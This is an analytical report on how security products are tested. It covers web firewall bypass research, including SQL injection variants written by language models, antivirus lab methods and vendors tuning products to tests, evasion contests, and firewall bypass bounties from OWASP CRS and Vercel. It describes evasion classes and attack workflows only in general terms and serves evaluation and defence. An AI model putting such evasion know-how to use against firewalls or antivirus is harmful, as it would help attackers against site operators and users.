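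A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework extracted the attack intact. A script checked this by comparing what arrived with what the team had sent. Akhavani and colleagues estimate that without this check, they could have misclassified more than half of the altered requests as bypasses, because most firewalls let through malformed requests they can't read, and frameworks usually can't read them either. The tests didn't carry out full attacks, since the applications only received and stored the text.

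The team then discarded alterations that contributed nothing and kept the simplest version of each bypass. That left 1,207 bypasses in 24 classes. They counted bypasses per pair of firewall and framework, so one alteration that works with three frameworks can count three times. The number of classes is probably more useful to someone repairing a firewall.

All the affected vendors acknowledged the findings. Google gave the report a high priority and paid a reward. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and ModSecurity acknowledged every bypass reported to it. Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules with a newer set that dealt with the problem.

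The team also built a prototype that sits in front of the firewall and enforces the official format for one type of request. In a test on 63 bypasses of that type, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8 in standard form, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked those 8. A defender can therefore block a family of bypasses without writing a rule for each, at least for the kinds the team had already found.

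### Variants written by language models

In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) produced 240,000 SQL injection payloads, most of them written by language models. They tried about 200,000 valid ones on ten firewalls. They also ran the payloads against a real database to see which worked as commands.

The most successful generator's reported average bypass rate of 22.73% is misleading because it counts the share of payloads that ran on the database as an eleventh bypass rate, alongside those for the ten firewalls. Over the firewalls alone, that generator averages 18.6% and falls from first place to third. Even the corrected average is a poor guide to any one product, because six of the ten "firewalls" are two open-source programs running the Core Rule Set at three levels of strictness, and hardly anything got through at the two stricter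 levels.

How well each firewall did depended on which generator produced the payloads. Two machine-learning filters, both research prototypes trained on public data, let through between 38% and 92% of payloads, depending on the generator. The ranking of the commercial products also changed. One generator got 49.5% of its payloads past Cloudflare and none past AWS, while another got 10.4% past Cloudflare and 33% past AWS. Whether Cloudflare or AWS ranked higher in a suite built on only one of these generators would therefore depend on which one it used.

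Karakoc and Yilmaz sorted by hand all 813 payloads that one generator got past ModSecurity at its most lenient setting. About 11% were malformed and another 29% were trivial expressions, so neither group posed a real threat. Removing both groups cuts that generator's bypass rate from 16.3% to about 9.7%.

In one experiment, they measured 11 published attacks unaltered, then measured variants produced by two generators. On the paper's average (database included), the originals scored 28.9%, one set of variants 29.8% and the other 35.8%. Most of the success came from the choice of starting attacks rather than the alterations. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably find more.

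### What a clean result rules out

The two studies together show that a product can do well against one class of evasion and badly against another, so a good result is evidence only about the class tested. Akhavani and colleagues found no bypass of AWS's firewall, which is decent evidence that it handled the kinds of alteration they tried. (Their abstract lists AWS among the firewalls they bypassed, but their results and discussion report no AWS bypass.) In the other study, which altered the attack itself, a third of one generator's payloads passed AWS's firewall, though the configurations may have differed and not all of those payloads would have worked.

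An evasion test suite can establish whether a firewall handles a known class of evasion. A failure is solid evidence that it doesn't, provided the tester has checked that the variant works. A pass shows that the firewall handles the variants in the suite and suggests that it handles similar ones. Passing doesn't rule out other classes of evasion that the suite omits, no matter how many variants of the included classes are tested.

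### Keeping fixed bypasses fixed

Firewall developers also use these suites for regression testing, because a change to one rule can easily reopen a gap closed years ago. After fixing a bypass, they save the request that revealed it and send it again whenever they change the rules.

Since version 3.0, the Core Rule Set has required tests for every new rule and most changes to existing rules (OWASP CRS, 2017). The project released a framework for running these tests in 2017, partly to compare the effectiveness of other firewalls (OWASP CRS, *Testing WAFs FTW version 1.0 released*, 2017). The project now uses a successor called go-ftw (OWASP CRS, *Testing the Rule Set*).

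OWASP CRS's *Contribution Guidelines* call for both positive and negative tests. A positive test sends an attack and passes if the log shows that the intended rule was triggered. A negative test sends a legitimate request and passes if the rule isn't triggered. Developers need both because the easiest way to close a bypass is to make a rule so broad that it blocks ordinary visitors. Bypasses that outsiders report through a bounty can also become tests.

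Developers expect to pass all their own regression tests, so a perfect score shows only that their earlier fixes still work and is not a detection rate. GoTestWAF can import many of the Core Rule Set's tests, and a firewall that runs those rules would have an advantage on the imported tests over one with equally good rules of its own.

### Why public suites age

Vendors can download a public suite and write a rule for each variant their firewall misses, or train a model on the variants. Either approach raises their score even if the firewall is no better at recognising new variants. GoTestWAF is also one of the sources for open-appsec's payload collection, so a vendor that tunes its product on one is also preparing for the other.

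*WAPP* (2026), a paper on a firewall that learns from a site's normal traffic, cites earlier warnings about data leakage and unrealistic timing in tests of machine-learning filters. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, for instance because the same attacks appear in both. The timing is unrealistic if the model trains on attacks from after the test period, because a filter in real use couldn't have seen them yet.

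A higher score on an old list is therefore hard to interpret. For example, the 13-point rise in the detection rate of F5's NGINX App Protect could come from a general improvement or from tuning to open-appsec's list. If open-appsec's account is right, Imperva's redirect is an extreme case, in which a firewall responds to the testing tool regardless of what the tool sends.

A tester can check whether a firewall was tuned to the published variants by writing new ones of the same classes and comparing the two scores. If the firewall blocks 99% of the published variants but only 80% of equally difficult new ones, the gap is probably due to tuning. One advantage of a generator over a fixed list is that it can produce these new variants. Akhavani and colleagues published their code and the grammars from which it builds requests, but withheld the sensitive bypass requests until vendors had fixed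 the flaws. Anyone can use the code to produce new variants, but only of the kinds the grammars describe.

Keeping the new variants secret keeps them useful for longer, but then vendors can't check or dispute individual results. A tester could publish each set after using it and write another for the next round. The old sets would still work as regression tests.

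## How has antivirus testing coped with new malware and with products tuned to the test?

Web firewall vendors can tune their products to a public test suite because much of it stays the same from year to year. Antivirus laboratories replace their malware samples for every test, so memorising the last set helps a vendor much less. But by the time a laboratory has collected a sample, vendors often have it too, so a high score may show only that they keep up with malware already in circulation. Even a vendor that doesn't know the samples may know who is testing it, and can send the tester a different product from the one its customers use.

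### Collections, live attacks and harmless files

The oldest kind of test runs a product over a collection of malicious files. The German laboratory AV-TEST uses widespread Windows malware found during the test or in the four weeks before it. According to AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows*, the product first scans the files, and the testers then run every file that the scan missed. Running them matters because products recognise some malware only by its behaviour.

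The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives does much the same, but scans the files with and without an internet connection. Many products look files up on the vendor's servers (the "cloud"), and the difference between the two scans' results shows how much a product depends on those servers.

The British company Virus Bulletin tests only whether a product recognises a file without running it. Virus Bulletin (2025) describes its VB100 test as a certification rather than a comparison, and vendors pay to take part. An older edition of its *VB100 procedures* set the pass mark at a 75% detection rate and the top grade at 99.5%. Under those rules, a vendor couldn't normally withdraw a product once the test had begun, so a bad result still appeared.

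Live tests, which the laboratories call "real-world" tests, start earlier in the attack. AV-TEST opens an infected website or email that it discovered within the past 24 hours. It runs the same attack against all products at the same time, on identically configured computers. A product can block the address, stop the download or halt the malware once it runs. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* likewise credits a product no matter which of its components prevents or reverses the damage.

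Usable live attacks are scarce. According to *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives evaluates tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year but discards many because they are duplicates, disappear during the test, or carry attacks that fail against the up-to-date software on the test computer. It had 200 cases left for those two months.

SE Labs, a London laboratory, adds attacks by its own staff. Its *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) covers 75 attacks from public websites and emails, plus 25 targeted attacks in which the testers try to take over the computer step by step. The testers record whether they managed to look around the system, steal a document, gain full control and use it, for example to steal passwords. A product loses more points the further they get.

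All these laboratories also test for false alarms. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 AV-TEST copied more than 1.5 million harmless programs to each test computer. Thirteen of the 14 products flagged at most two. SE Labs uses only 100 legitimate programs and websites but weights them by popularity, so blocking Microsoft Word lowers a product's score far more than blocking an obscure toolbar.

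AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms. It explains in its *False Alarm Test* (2026) that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor that accepts false positives. In March 2026, F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rates, missing two samples each, but they also raised 19 false alarms each. Both received a lower award than Microsoft, which missed seven samples but raised only three false alarms.

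### Scores near 100%

| Test in 2026 | Products | Malicious test cases | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, March–April | 14 | more than 12,000 | 8 products caught everything |
| AV-Comparatives, files, March | 20 | 10,000 | 99.09% to 99.98% |
| SE Labs, April–June | 11 | 100 | 90% to 100% |

In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the source of the second row, 14 of the 20 products missed between two and nine samples out of 10,000, and AV-Comparatives puts all 14 in the same group. Differences this small can easily arise by chance. If two equally good products missed 11 samples between them, the split would be two and nine or more uneven about one time in fifteen, and a gap that large is more likely between the best and worst of 14 products.

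The 14 products also use only seven detection engines. G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's; F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV use Avira's; and AVG and Norton use Avast's. Avast, AVG and Norton have identical figures throughout the results.

The age of the samples partly explains the high scores. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples in early February and tested in early March, with every product fully updated. Vendors had about a month to find the same files and add them to their lists. Since 2026, AV-Comparatives has started with slightly over 10,000 samples and removed some that every product caught, oldest first. This lowers the scores a little, but not enough to separate the leading products.

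AV-TEST's live attacks are at most a day old, and most products still stop nearly all of them. Eight of the 14 products caught every live attack and every file in the collection. Kaspersky and Microsoft each fell short once on the collection, and Avira fell short once on the live attacks. These results are good evidence that the leading products protect ordinary users against malware that is already spreading. AV-Comparatives cautions that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in that test.

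Targeted attacks distinguish products better than public ones do. Seven of the 11 products SE Labs tested stopped all 75 public attacks, but only Kaspersky and Malwarebytes stopped all 25 targeted ones. Webroot stopped every public attack but missed ten of the targeted ones. An overall score of 90% doesn't show that difference, and Webroot would have scored 100% on a test with only public malware.

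### Freezing a product to test it on the future

A retrospective test measures how well a product recognises malware that its makers haven't seen. Andreas Marx of AV-TEST set out the idea at a conference in 2002. In *Retrospective testing*, Marx points out that small tests suggested most products could recognise 15% to 55% of new viruses by general features, though some marketing departments claimed up to 95%. To check these figures, he saved the updates of about 20 programs over more than nine months.

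AV-Comparatives later ran such tests regularly. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), it proceeded as follows:

1. It froze 12 products with the updates they had on 3 March 2015.
2. It collected 1,463 malware samples that first appeared shortly after that date and were spreading widely.
3. It scanned the samples with the frozen products, without an internet connection, so that no newer information could reach them.
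4. It ran every sample that a scan had missed, to see whether the product would stop it by its behaviour.
5. It counted a sample as blocked only if the product stopped all its harmful actions, and gave half credit if the product left the decision to the user.

Eleven of the 12 also have scores in AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015), an ordinary test with 131,189 recent samples and full internet access. The false alarms in the table come from that test.

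| Product | Ordinary test | Retrospective test | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.7% | 99% | 9 |
| F-Secure | 99.8% | 93% | 19 |
| eScan | 99.7% | 93% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 99.9% | 92% | 9 |
| BullGuard | 99.7% | 90% | 19 |
| ESET | 98.6% | 86% | 1 |
| Emsisoft | 99.6% | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 99.4% | 67% | 77 |
| Lavasoft | 99.7% | 53% | 19 |
| Fortinet | 99.6% | 51% | 6 |
| ThreatTrack | 98.9% | 47% | 50 |

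The average fell from 99.5% in the ordinary test to 77% on new malware, and the gap between the best and worst products grew from 1.3 percentage points to 52. Products that ranked higher in the ordinary test tended to rank higher on new malware too, with a rank correlation of about 0.64, but the ordinary score was a poor guide to any one product. ESET had the lowest ordinary score of the 11 and still blocked 86% of the new malware, while Lavasoft detected 99.7% in the ordinary test and blocked only 53% of the new malware.

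Lavasoft used Bitdefender's engine, as did BullGuard, Emsisoft, eScan and F-Secure. These five products and Bitdefender's own scored between 99.6% and 99.8% in the ordinary test, but between 53% and 99% in the retrospective test. The wider spread is probably due to differences in the features built around the engine, especially those that watch how a program behaves.

Emsisoft's 76% depends on the half-credit rule. It blocked 777 samples by itself and asked the user about another 667. It would have stopped nearly 99% of the samples if users had always answered correctly, and 53% if they had always answered wrongly.

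The drop came partly from the malware being new and partly from the retrospective test cutting the products off from the cloud. Vendors had objected to this before. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), where 13 products scored between 57% and 98%, the laboratory called the objection "a marketing excuse". It argued that cloud services mostly list known malware, and that some products that depend on the cloud still missed some of the samples several weeks later, even with full cloud access.

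That answers only part of the objection, because a cloud service can add a new sample within hours, and customers who are online benefit from that. Disconnection can lower detection even for malware at least a month old. In the laboratory's own scans for March 2026, products detected an average of 96.8% of samples online and 91.2% offline, and Panda's detection rate fell from 88.2% to 56.1%. The retrospective scores are therefore best read as a measure of what a product can do before it gets outside help, and they probably understate the protection connected users would have had.

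The 2015 test is the latest listed on AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* page. Participation was optional, and the laboratory ran the test only if enough vendors signed up. The test was also laborious, and its results took months to appear. Live tests have taken over part of its role because they use very new malware, but they measure the product together with its vendor's speed of response. A customer may care only about that combination, but testing a frozen product reveals more about how it would handle malware that nobody has reported yet.

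### Viruses made for a magazine

In 2006, the American magazine Consumer Reports commissioned the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators to create about 5,500 variants of known viruses so that it could test antivirus products on new malware. No vendor had seen the variants, so a product could detect them only by what they shared with older viruses or by how they behaved.

Antivirus companies, including McAfee, objected that new viruses can escape from a laboratory and that testers shouldn't create more of them. The magazine replied that it had kept the variants in a closed laboratory environment. Its criticism of the tests of the time was also fair, since a product can score well on a collection of old viruses just by having them on its list of known viruses.

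Malware variants created for a test could escape, and they may not represent real threats. Their makers decide how far to depart from the originals, and that choice largely determines the scores, but malware authors might make quite different changes. A retrospective test avoids both problems by waiting for real malware to appear, although it can't measure how well products would detect attacks that nobody has launched.

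### A different product for the testers

On 30 April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly withdrew the rankings and certificates they had given that year to Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company. They had found that the versions Qihoo submitted for testing had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. Most of its users in China had the opposite settings by default. The laboratories judged that these default settings gave users considerably less protection and a higher risk of false alarms.

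Qihoo first confirmed that it had adjusted some settings for the tests and, after further questions, that the engines differed too. It had also accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of manipulating tests. The laboratories found their own names in both rivals' software but accepted the companies' explanations. A few days later, the laboratories withdrew Tencent's awards as well, because its products contained optimisations that improved its speed-test results but did little for users.

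The scores may have been accurate for the product on the test computer, but most customers had a different one. Using fresh samples doesn't prevent this problem. A laboratory can guard against it by downloading the product as a customer would, keeping the default settings, and comparing any version the vendor supplies with the public one.

Current practice only partly ensures that products are tested as the public gets them. AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives test home products with default settings. SE Labs follows the vendor's recommendations if it receives any. Virus Bulletin invites vendors to send updated versions and configuration instructions before each test. Its older rules commit it to staying as close as possible to what the public gets and to reporting substantial deviations.

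Virus Bulletin's rules also say that if solving a technical problem means showing the vendor some of the samples, Virus Bulletin may postpone the test until it has a set the vendor hasn't seen.

### NSS Labs sues the standards body

Testers and vendors also disagree about how much influence vendors should have over tests. In September 2018, the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, ESET and Symantec under American competition law. AMTSO, whose members include both vendors and laboratories, had recently adopted a testing standard that NSS opposed. NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow the standard, and that some used their licence terms to prevent independent tests.

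AMTSO denied the allegations and said its standard was voluntary and made tests fairer and more transparent. CrowdStrike accused NSS of running a pay-to-play business and of obtaining products by deception. CrowdStrike and NSS had been in dispute since 2017, when NSS published a poor result for CrowdStrike's main product.

They settled in 2019. NSS retracted that result, acknowledging that its test had been incomplete and that it hadn't configured the product properly. NSS dropped the case against the others in December 2019 and closed in October 2020. No court decided whether there had been a boycott. The retraction supports the vendors' argument that a tester should let them check the configuration, but a vendor that can check it can also adjust it for the test, as Qihoo had done three years before the lawsuit.

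### What the AMTSO standard requires

The current standard consists largely of duties to inform and to listen. AMTSO's *Virus Bulletin VB100 2026 Test Series* (2026) checks the VB100 tests of April to June 2026 against its 49 criteria. A tester must, among other things:

- announce the test in advance and publish a plan that explains the method, the scoring and the source of the samples
- offer every vendor the status of participant without an extra fee
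- let participants review their product's configuration, see the test records and comment on the results
- keep the logs until all disputes are over
- disclose how it funded the test and any conflict of interest that could affect the results

Under its test plan, Virus Bulletin notifies vendors at least ten days before a test. It sends them preliminary results seven to ten working days after the test begins, and they have at least a week to dispute them. For the spring tests, AMTSO's assessor invited 20 vendors to comment. Two did, and neither raised a problem with the method.

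Vendors have fewer obligations than testers. The tester must offer participants the chance to sign their own attestation and ask them to disclose any unlicensed third-party material. A vendor can decline to become a participant, but the tester can still include its product. AMTSO's *MRG-Effitas July 2026 360 Degree Consumer Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists only Avast and Norton, two brands of the same company, as participants. The other six products are "included", the same status that all vendors but Imperva had in SecureIQLab's 2026 firewall test.

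The standard lets testers decide how difficult the test is. They must describe in their plan how they chose and checked the samples, but no criterion sets how new, numerous or varied the samples must be. No criterion requires them to test for false alarms or attempt evasion either, so a tester could comply fully with a test that every product passes.

The standard also has no direct check for the kind of substitution Qihoo practised. The report must name the product and its version, but none of the 49 criteria requires the tester to compare the submitted copy with the one customers receive. AMTSO relies partly on the tester's word that a test is fair. For example, Virus Bulletin signed a statement in its plan that it will treat all products fairly and equally.

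### Contests in evading antivirus software

Hackers and researchers have also tested antivirus software by holding contests to evade it. One contest, Race to Zero, ran alongside the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2008. Contestants received samples of known viruses and other attack code, altered them and uploaded them to a website that checked them with several antivirus engines. The first to get a sample past every engine won the round, and the rounds became harder. The winning team completed all the rounds during the conference.

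Antivirus companies had criticised the contest as soon as the organisers announced it. They said it would encourage people to write malware and produce more samples for an industry already struggling with the volume. The organisers replied that they wouldn't release the altered samples. They wanted to show how little effort it takes to defeat products that rely on recognising known files, and which vendors did worse than others.

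The contest supported the first of these points. It couldn't show how often customers would have been harmed, because the website only scanned the files, and a complete product on a real computer might have stopped some of the files once they ran.

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competitions, held annually from 2019 to 2022, had a more careful design. In the first, the security companies Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay gave contestants 50 malicious Windows programs and three machine-learning models that classified files without running them. Contestants altered the programs to evade the models and earned a point each time a program got past a model, up to 150 points. Each altered program had to behave exactly as before, which the organisers checked by running it in an isolated environment.

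The winner, William Fleshman, got all 50 programs past all three models. A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil also defeated all three. But contestants had complete copies of the models to study, which made the task much easier than attacking a commercial product. These were also research models without a commercial product's other defences. The contest therefore shows that a static classifier is fragile when attackers can examine it, but provides little evidence of how long a full product would resist attack.

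In 2020, Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI took over as the main organisers and split the competition into two parts. Defenders first submitted their own models, which had to detect at least 90% of ordinary malware with a false positive rate below 1%. The false positive limit kept out models that resist attack by blocking almost everything. Attackers then sent altered programs to the models over the internet and learned only whether each model classified them as malicious.

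The organisers ranked attackers by the number of successful evasions and broke ties by the number of queries, meaning how many times an attacker had submitted a program to a model for a verdict. If two attackers got every program past every model, one with 500 queries and the other with 5,000, both would have a success rate of 100%, but the first would have needed a tenth of the attempts. In real use, every attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

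Query counts measure only part of an attacker's effort. An attacker can finish developing an attack on a similar model before querying the target, so a low count may follow weeks of work. The count also doesn't measure skill or computing costs.

In 2020, the Brazilian team again found ways past every model, including the winning defence, although that defence resisted attacks better than its competitors. It came from a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and it combined several models and stored earlier queries, which helps against an attacker who sends many similar files. The 2021 competition added a track for phishing pages, and in 2022 phishing and face recognition replaced malware.

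### How current laboratory tests handle evasion

The regular laboratory tests now include some evasion, but the testers choose the attacks in advance. AV-TEST runs a separate Advanced Threat Protection test with ten scenarios, using ransomware (which locks a victim's files and demands money) and programs that steal data. It changes the attack techniques from one test to the next, according to AV-TEST's *ATP test how easily Windows can be tricked by malware*. Seven of the ten products in that test got top scores.

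The laboratory records each step of an attack, so a product that misses the malware at first can still earn credit for stopping it later. AV-TEST's *Advanced testing confronting malware lurking in seemingly harmless software* describes the same design for 19 products tested in September and October 2025. AV-Comparatives runs a comparable test of business products against multi-stage attacks, and 11 of 14 products passed it in 2026, according to PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

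Because these attacks take so much work, tests include few of them. By the same calculation as for Imperva's zero false positives, a product that stops all ten of AV-TEST's scenarios could still miss up to a quarter of similar attacks, and one that stops all 25 of SE Labs' targeted attacks could miss up to about 11%. Both figures assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and nobody can draw such a sample.

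The tests also don't go as far as a determined attacker would. SE Labs says it uses public hacking tools and doesn't write unique malware, "so there is no technical reason" for any vendor to do poorly. Most products still let at least one of its targeted attacks through. An attacker with a custom tool, or one who keeps changing a failed attack until it works, would presumably succeed more often.

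## What do bounties for web firewall bypasses find?

Bounty hunters have a strong incentive to keep changing an attack until it works, unlike a laboratory that runs a fixed set of attacks. Two bounties for web firewall bypasses are documented in some detail, one for the OWASP Core Rule Set in 2022 and one for the hosting company Vercel's firewall in December 2025.

### No reports, then 175

The volunteers who maintain the Core Rule Set adopted a bounty programme and stricter working practices because of a mistake of their own. According to The Daily Swig's *Years-old WAF bypass flaw was discovered in June*, the rules had contained a severe bypass since 2017, and Christian Folini, the project's co-lead, took personal blame for it.

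Volunteer projects can rarely afford a bounty, so Yahoo's security team added the OWASP CRS firewall rules to the company's existing bounty programme and Yahoo paid the rewards. The project's volunteers fixed the rules. The first attempt drew no reports, although OWASP CRS describes it as well prepared.

Yahoo's regular bounty hunters didn't want to learn the Core Rule Set for a single event. The rules are long search patterns in a specialised language, and finding a gap means studying them or trying many input variations against them. One hunter asked Folini why anyone would share a firewall bypass with the project. A hunter who kept a bypass private might be able to use it to attack, or earn bounties on, any website that relies on the same rules.

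For the second attempt, the bounty platform Intigriti invited people who had already published firewall bypasses. It also did the initial sorting of reports and offered special prizes. This private programme ran for three weeks in spring 2022 and produced 175 reports. Folini attributes the difference from the first attempt mainly to the participants, a "completely different group of attackers".

The first attempt's failure to find a bypass was therefore almost no evidence of how well the rules worked. If the project had stopped there, it could truthfully have advertised that a well-prepared bounty had found no bypass.

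### What counts as one finding

| What the maintainers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports | 175 |
| Payloads extracted from the reports | 511 |
| Partial rule set bypasses | about a dozen |
| Full rule set bypasses | 0 |
| Payloads closed as not worth fixing | 5 |
| Findings that only other software can fix | 2 |

The organisers assess each numbered report and pay for it according to its severity. The average report contained about three payloads.

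Hunters could raise a report's severity by including several payloads, and rewards rose steeply with severity. Including several payloads also made the organisers less likely to reject the report as a duplicate. Yahoo and Intigriti advise hunters to submit each finding separately, but hunters must know the Core Rule Set well to see that two similar payloads should trigger different rules.

The maintainers had expected about two findings a week. At that rate, 175 reports would have taken 88 weeks and 511 payloads almost five years. They worked much faster, but they tracked progress by report and assumed that closing a report dealt with every payload in it.

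At a retreat in late October 2022, the developers cut their list of open payloads from 40 to a handful in a few days. Then they reran all the payloads for the first time, including those from closed reports, and found about 50 that the rules didn't detect. They could do this only because sponsors had paid a developer to spend two weeks turning some 500 payloads into commands that resend the original request.

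The developers had to redesign some of the rules to stop about a dozen of the remaining payloads, which took several more months. In February 2023 they ran the full set again, and this time they were satisfied. The project now gives every payload its own number.

Neither 175 nor 511 is the number of separate weaknesses in the rules, because one change to a rule may stop ten payloads and one report may cover several unrelated gaps. Neither number can be used to calculate a detection rate, because hunters don't report the attempts that the firewall blocked.

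Some of the findings were weaknesses in ModSecurity, the program that applies the rules, rather than in the rules themselves. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity Request Body Parsing* describes several in how ModSecurity interpreted requests. Both major versions of the program needed repairs. A fixed list of attacks would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, since its author would have had to suspect them first.

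### Why the maintainers treat a single bypass as routine

Folini calls an individual bypass "more or less daily business". The maintainers receive many bypasses, close them one by one and do not expect to stop a dedicated attacker. They see the firewall as one layer of defence among several.

The maintainers reserved their highest severity rating for rule set bypasses, in which one input disables the firewall so that a second, ordinary attack goes undetected. A full bypass would make every rule useless at once. The bounty found only partial ones, which disabled some of the rules or worked only with certain types of request. Some had looked harmless when the maintainers first read them.

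The maintainers fixed the most dangerous findings first. OWASP CRS's *CRS version 3.3.3 and 3.2.2 covering several CVEs* (2022) announced new versions of the rules in September, by which time the project and ModSecurity's developers had dealt with all the partial rule set bypasses. They left the ordinary payloads until February. The dozen partial bypasses matter more for judging the rules than the other 500 or so payloads, but the total of 511 doesn't distinguish between them.

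Yahoo paid hunters extra if they also supplied a fix, which is unusual for a bounty. Folini estimates that these fixes closed about a third of the reports. Dealing with the reports still delayed the next major version of the rules by a year.

It didn't find every bypass, either. vuln.today's *Owasp Modsecurity Core Rule Set*, a page that tracks published flaws, lists another from January 2026, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. A bug in a single rule let SQL injection and other attacks through.

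### Vercel pays $50,000 per bypass

React2Shell, the flaw that prompted Cloudflare to inspect longer requests, became public on 3 December 2025. It let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. The affected software included Next.js, a popular web framework that Vercel maintains and whose sites it also hosts. Every unpatched site had the same publicly known weakness, so Folini's point that an attacker still needs a weakness in the application offered no reassurance.

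On 5 December, Vercel began offering $50,000 for each unique way past its firewall. Lachlan Davidson, who had reported React2Shell, took part with a research partner, whose account of the week is on sylvie.fyi. To claim a reward, participants had to capture a "flag", a secret value stored behind the firewall. An altered attack that no longer worked would have earned nothing, so the count of bypasses excludes the broken payloads that inflate some benchmarks.

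The pair had a working bypass when the programme opened, but couldn't claim the reward immediately because Vercel had forgotten to put the flag in place. Their next bypass took about 12 hours. They suspect that Vercel overestimated how hard its firewall would be to bypass and underestimated how many capable people would devote their time to it for that much money.

Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports 116 researchers and over $1 million in rewards. Vercel updated its firewall 20 times in 48 hours as the reports came in. Those 48 hours were probably only the busiest part of the programme, which lasted about a week, because two researchers were still submitting bypasses on the second-to-last day. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* quotes Vercel executive Talha Tariq calling the programme the "best million dollars spent".

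The Core Rule Set's volunteers took about nine months to make their repairs, but their job was very different from Vercel's. Vercel's staff had to recognise attacks on one flaw, and they can update the firewall for all customers at once because they run it themselves. The volunteers write rules against many kinds of attack for websites they have never seen. Their repairs must not block those sites' legitimate visitors, and other people have to install them.

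### Twenty bypasses or 23?

Vercel says the hunters found 20 unique techniques. According to the account on sylvie.fyi, 23 bypasses earned bounties, including five from the pair.

At $50,000 each, 20 bypasses would cost exactly $1 million and 23 would cost $1.15 million, so Vercel's "over $1 million" fits 23 slightly better. But Vercel may have paid less for some bypasses. Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses* reports that another team earned $170,000, which isn't a multiple of $50,000, though that team may instead have shared a reward with someone else.

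Both counts could be right if Vercel paid for 23 bypasses and later grouped them into 20 techniques. There is more than one sensible way to decide whether two bypasses are the same. For example, the pair describe two of their five paid bypasses as using the same idea, with the second only taking it further. Vercel had reason to pay for both if its fix for the first didn't stop the second, but a researcher classifying techniques might well count them as one.

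A difference of three is small, but the same problem affects any comparison between bounties. The Core Rule Set's 511 payloads and Vercel's 20 techniques are in different units, so their ratio doesn't show which firewall is better.

Vercel's total also seems to have depended on a few teams. *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, a 2026 conference talk by maple3142 and Ginoah, lists ten bypasses, though Vercel may not have paid for all of them. Hacktron must have had at least four paid bypasses if no reward exceeded $50,000. Counting all ten from the talk, four from Hacktron and the earlier pair's five gives 19. Without those three teams, Vercel might have reported only a handful of bypasses in the same firewall.

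### Counting the attacks that got past

A firewall's log shows which requests it blocked, but the attacks it missed appear there as ordinary requests. Operators can therefore easily report how many attacks they stopped, but usually can't say what share of all attacks that was.

Vercel had a way round this because it had installed a second layer of protection, on the servers that run its customers' sites. This layer doesn't try to recognise an attack from the text of a request. As Vercel's Malte Ubl, who posts as cramforce, describes it, the mitigation removes the attacker's means of running code. If it stops an attempt, the firewall must already have let that attempt through. Operators with logs from both layers can calculate

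share missed = attacks stopped by the second layer ÷ (attacks blocked by the firewall + attacks stopped by the second layer)

Vercel's firewall blocked over 6 million attempts against sites with vulnerable versions of Next.js, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period. The opening of Vercel's post says data from the second layer show the firewall was "extraordinarily effective", but gives no rate. Ubl called it "very effective". As a hypothetical example, if the second layer had stopped another 600 attacks, the firewall would have missed about 0.01% of the total.

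This kind of measurement has a big advantage over a benchmark because it uses attacks that real attackers sent. But it doesn't count attacks that get past both layers, so its accuracy depends on how good the second layer is.

The second layer also seems not to have been in place for the first days, when the firewall was probably at its weakest. On 4 December, the pair found that an attack that bypassed the firewall still worked on a site hosted by Vercel, although Vercel's staff had told them that the platform had further protection. An engineer who posts as jrsyo describes patching "a vast number of old deployments" to install the new layer. The data would not include any attacks that succeeded on a site before engineers installed the layer there.

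The formula also counts attempts, and most attempts probably reused existing exploits. CyberScoop cites a count of nearly 200 working public exploits by mid-December. If attackers had used only those, 6 million attempts would average 30,000 per exploit. A firewall that recognises the popular exploits will score close to 100% on such traffic, even if a specialist with a new technique gets through every time.

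So Vercel's firewall could be very effective against the traffic it received and still have 20 or more bypasses that specialists could find in a week. The traffic data better indicate how many customers' sites were harmed, while the bounty better indicates what would happen to a site targeted by a skilled attacker. The two results also aren't independent. Vercel kept fixing the firewall as hunters reported bypasses, so much of the traffic probably went through a better firewall than the one the hunters first attacked.

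According to the jrsyo post, the firewall was not Vercel's last line of defence, and getting past it "wasn't the end of the world for us". The Core Rule Set maintainers hold a similar view, but the post's claim would have been true only of sites that already had the second layer.

Other companies can make a weaker version of the same check by looking at a website's responses. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that its firewall could match each request with the site's response, which helps customers find successful attacks that inspecting requests alone can miss. An attack that leaves no trace in the response would presumably still go unnoticed.

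### What the programmes agree to pay for

A bounty can count only the bypasses that its rules accept. The Russian security company Positive Technologies pays for bypasses of its own firewall, and its *PT Application Firewall* sets the top reward at 500,000 roubles, a small fraction of what Vercel offered. Payment depends on severity, on which the company's product security team has the final say, and a low-severity bypass may earn nothing.

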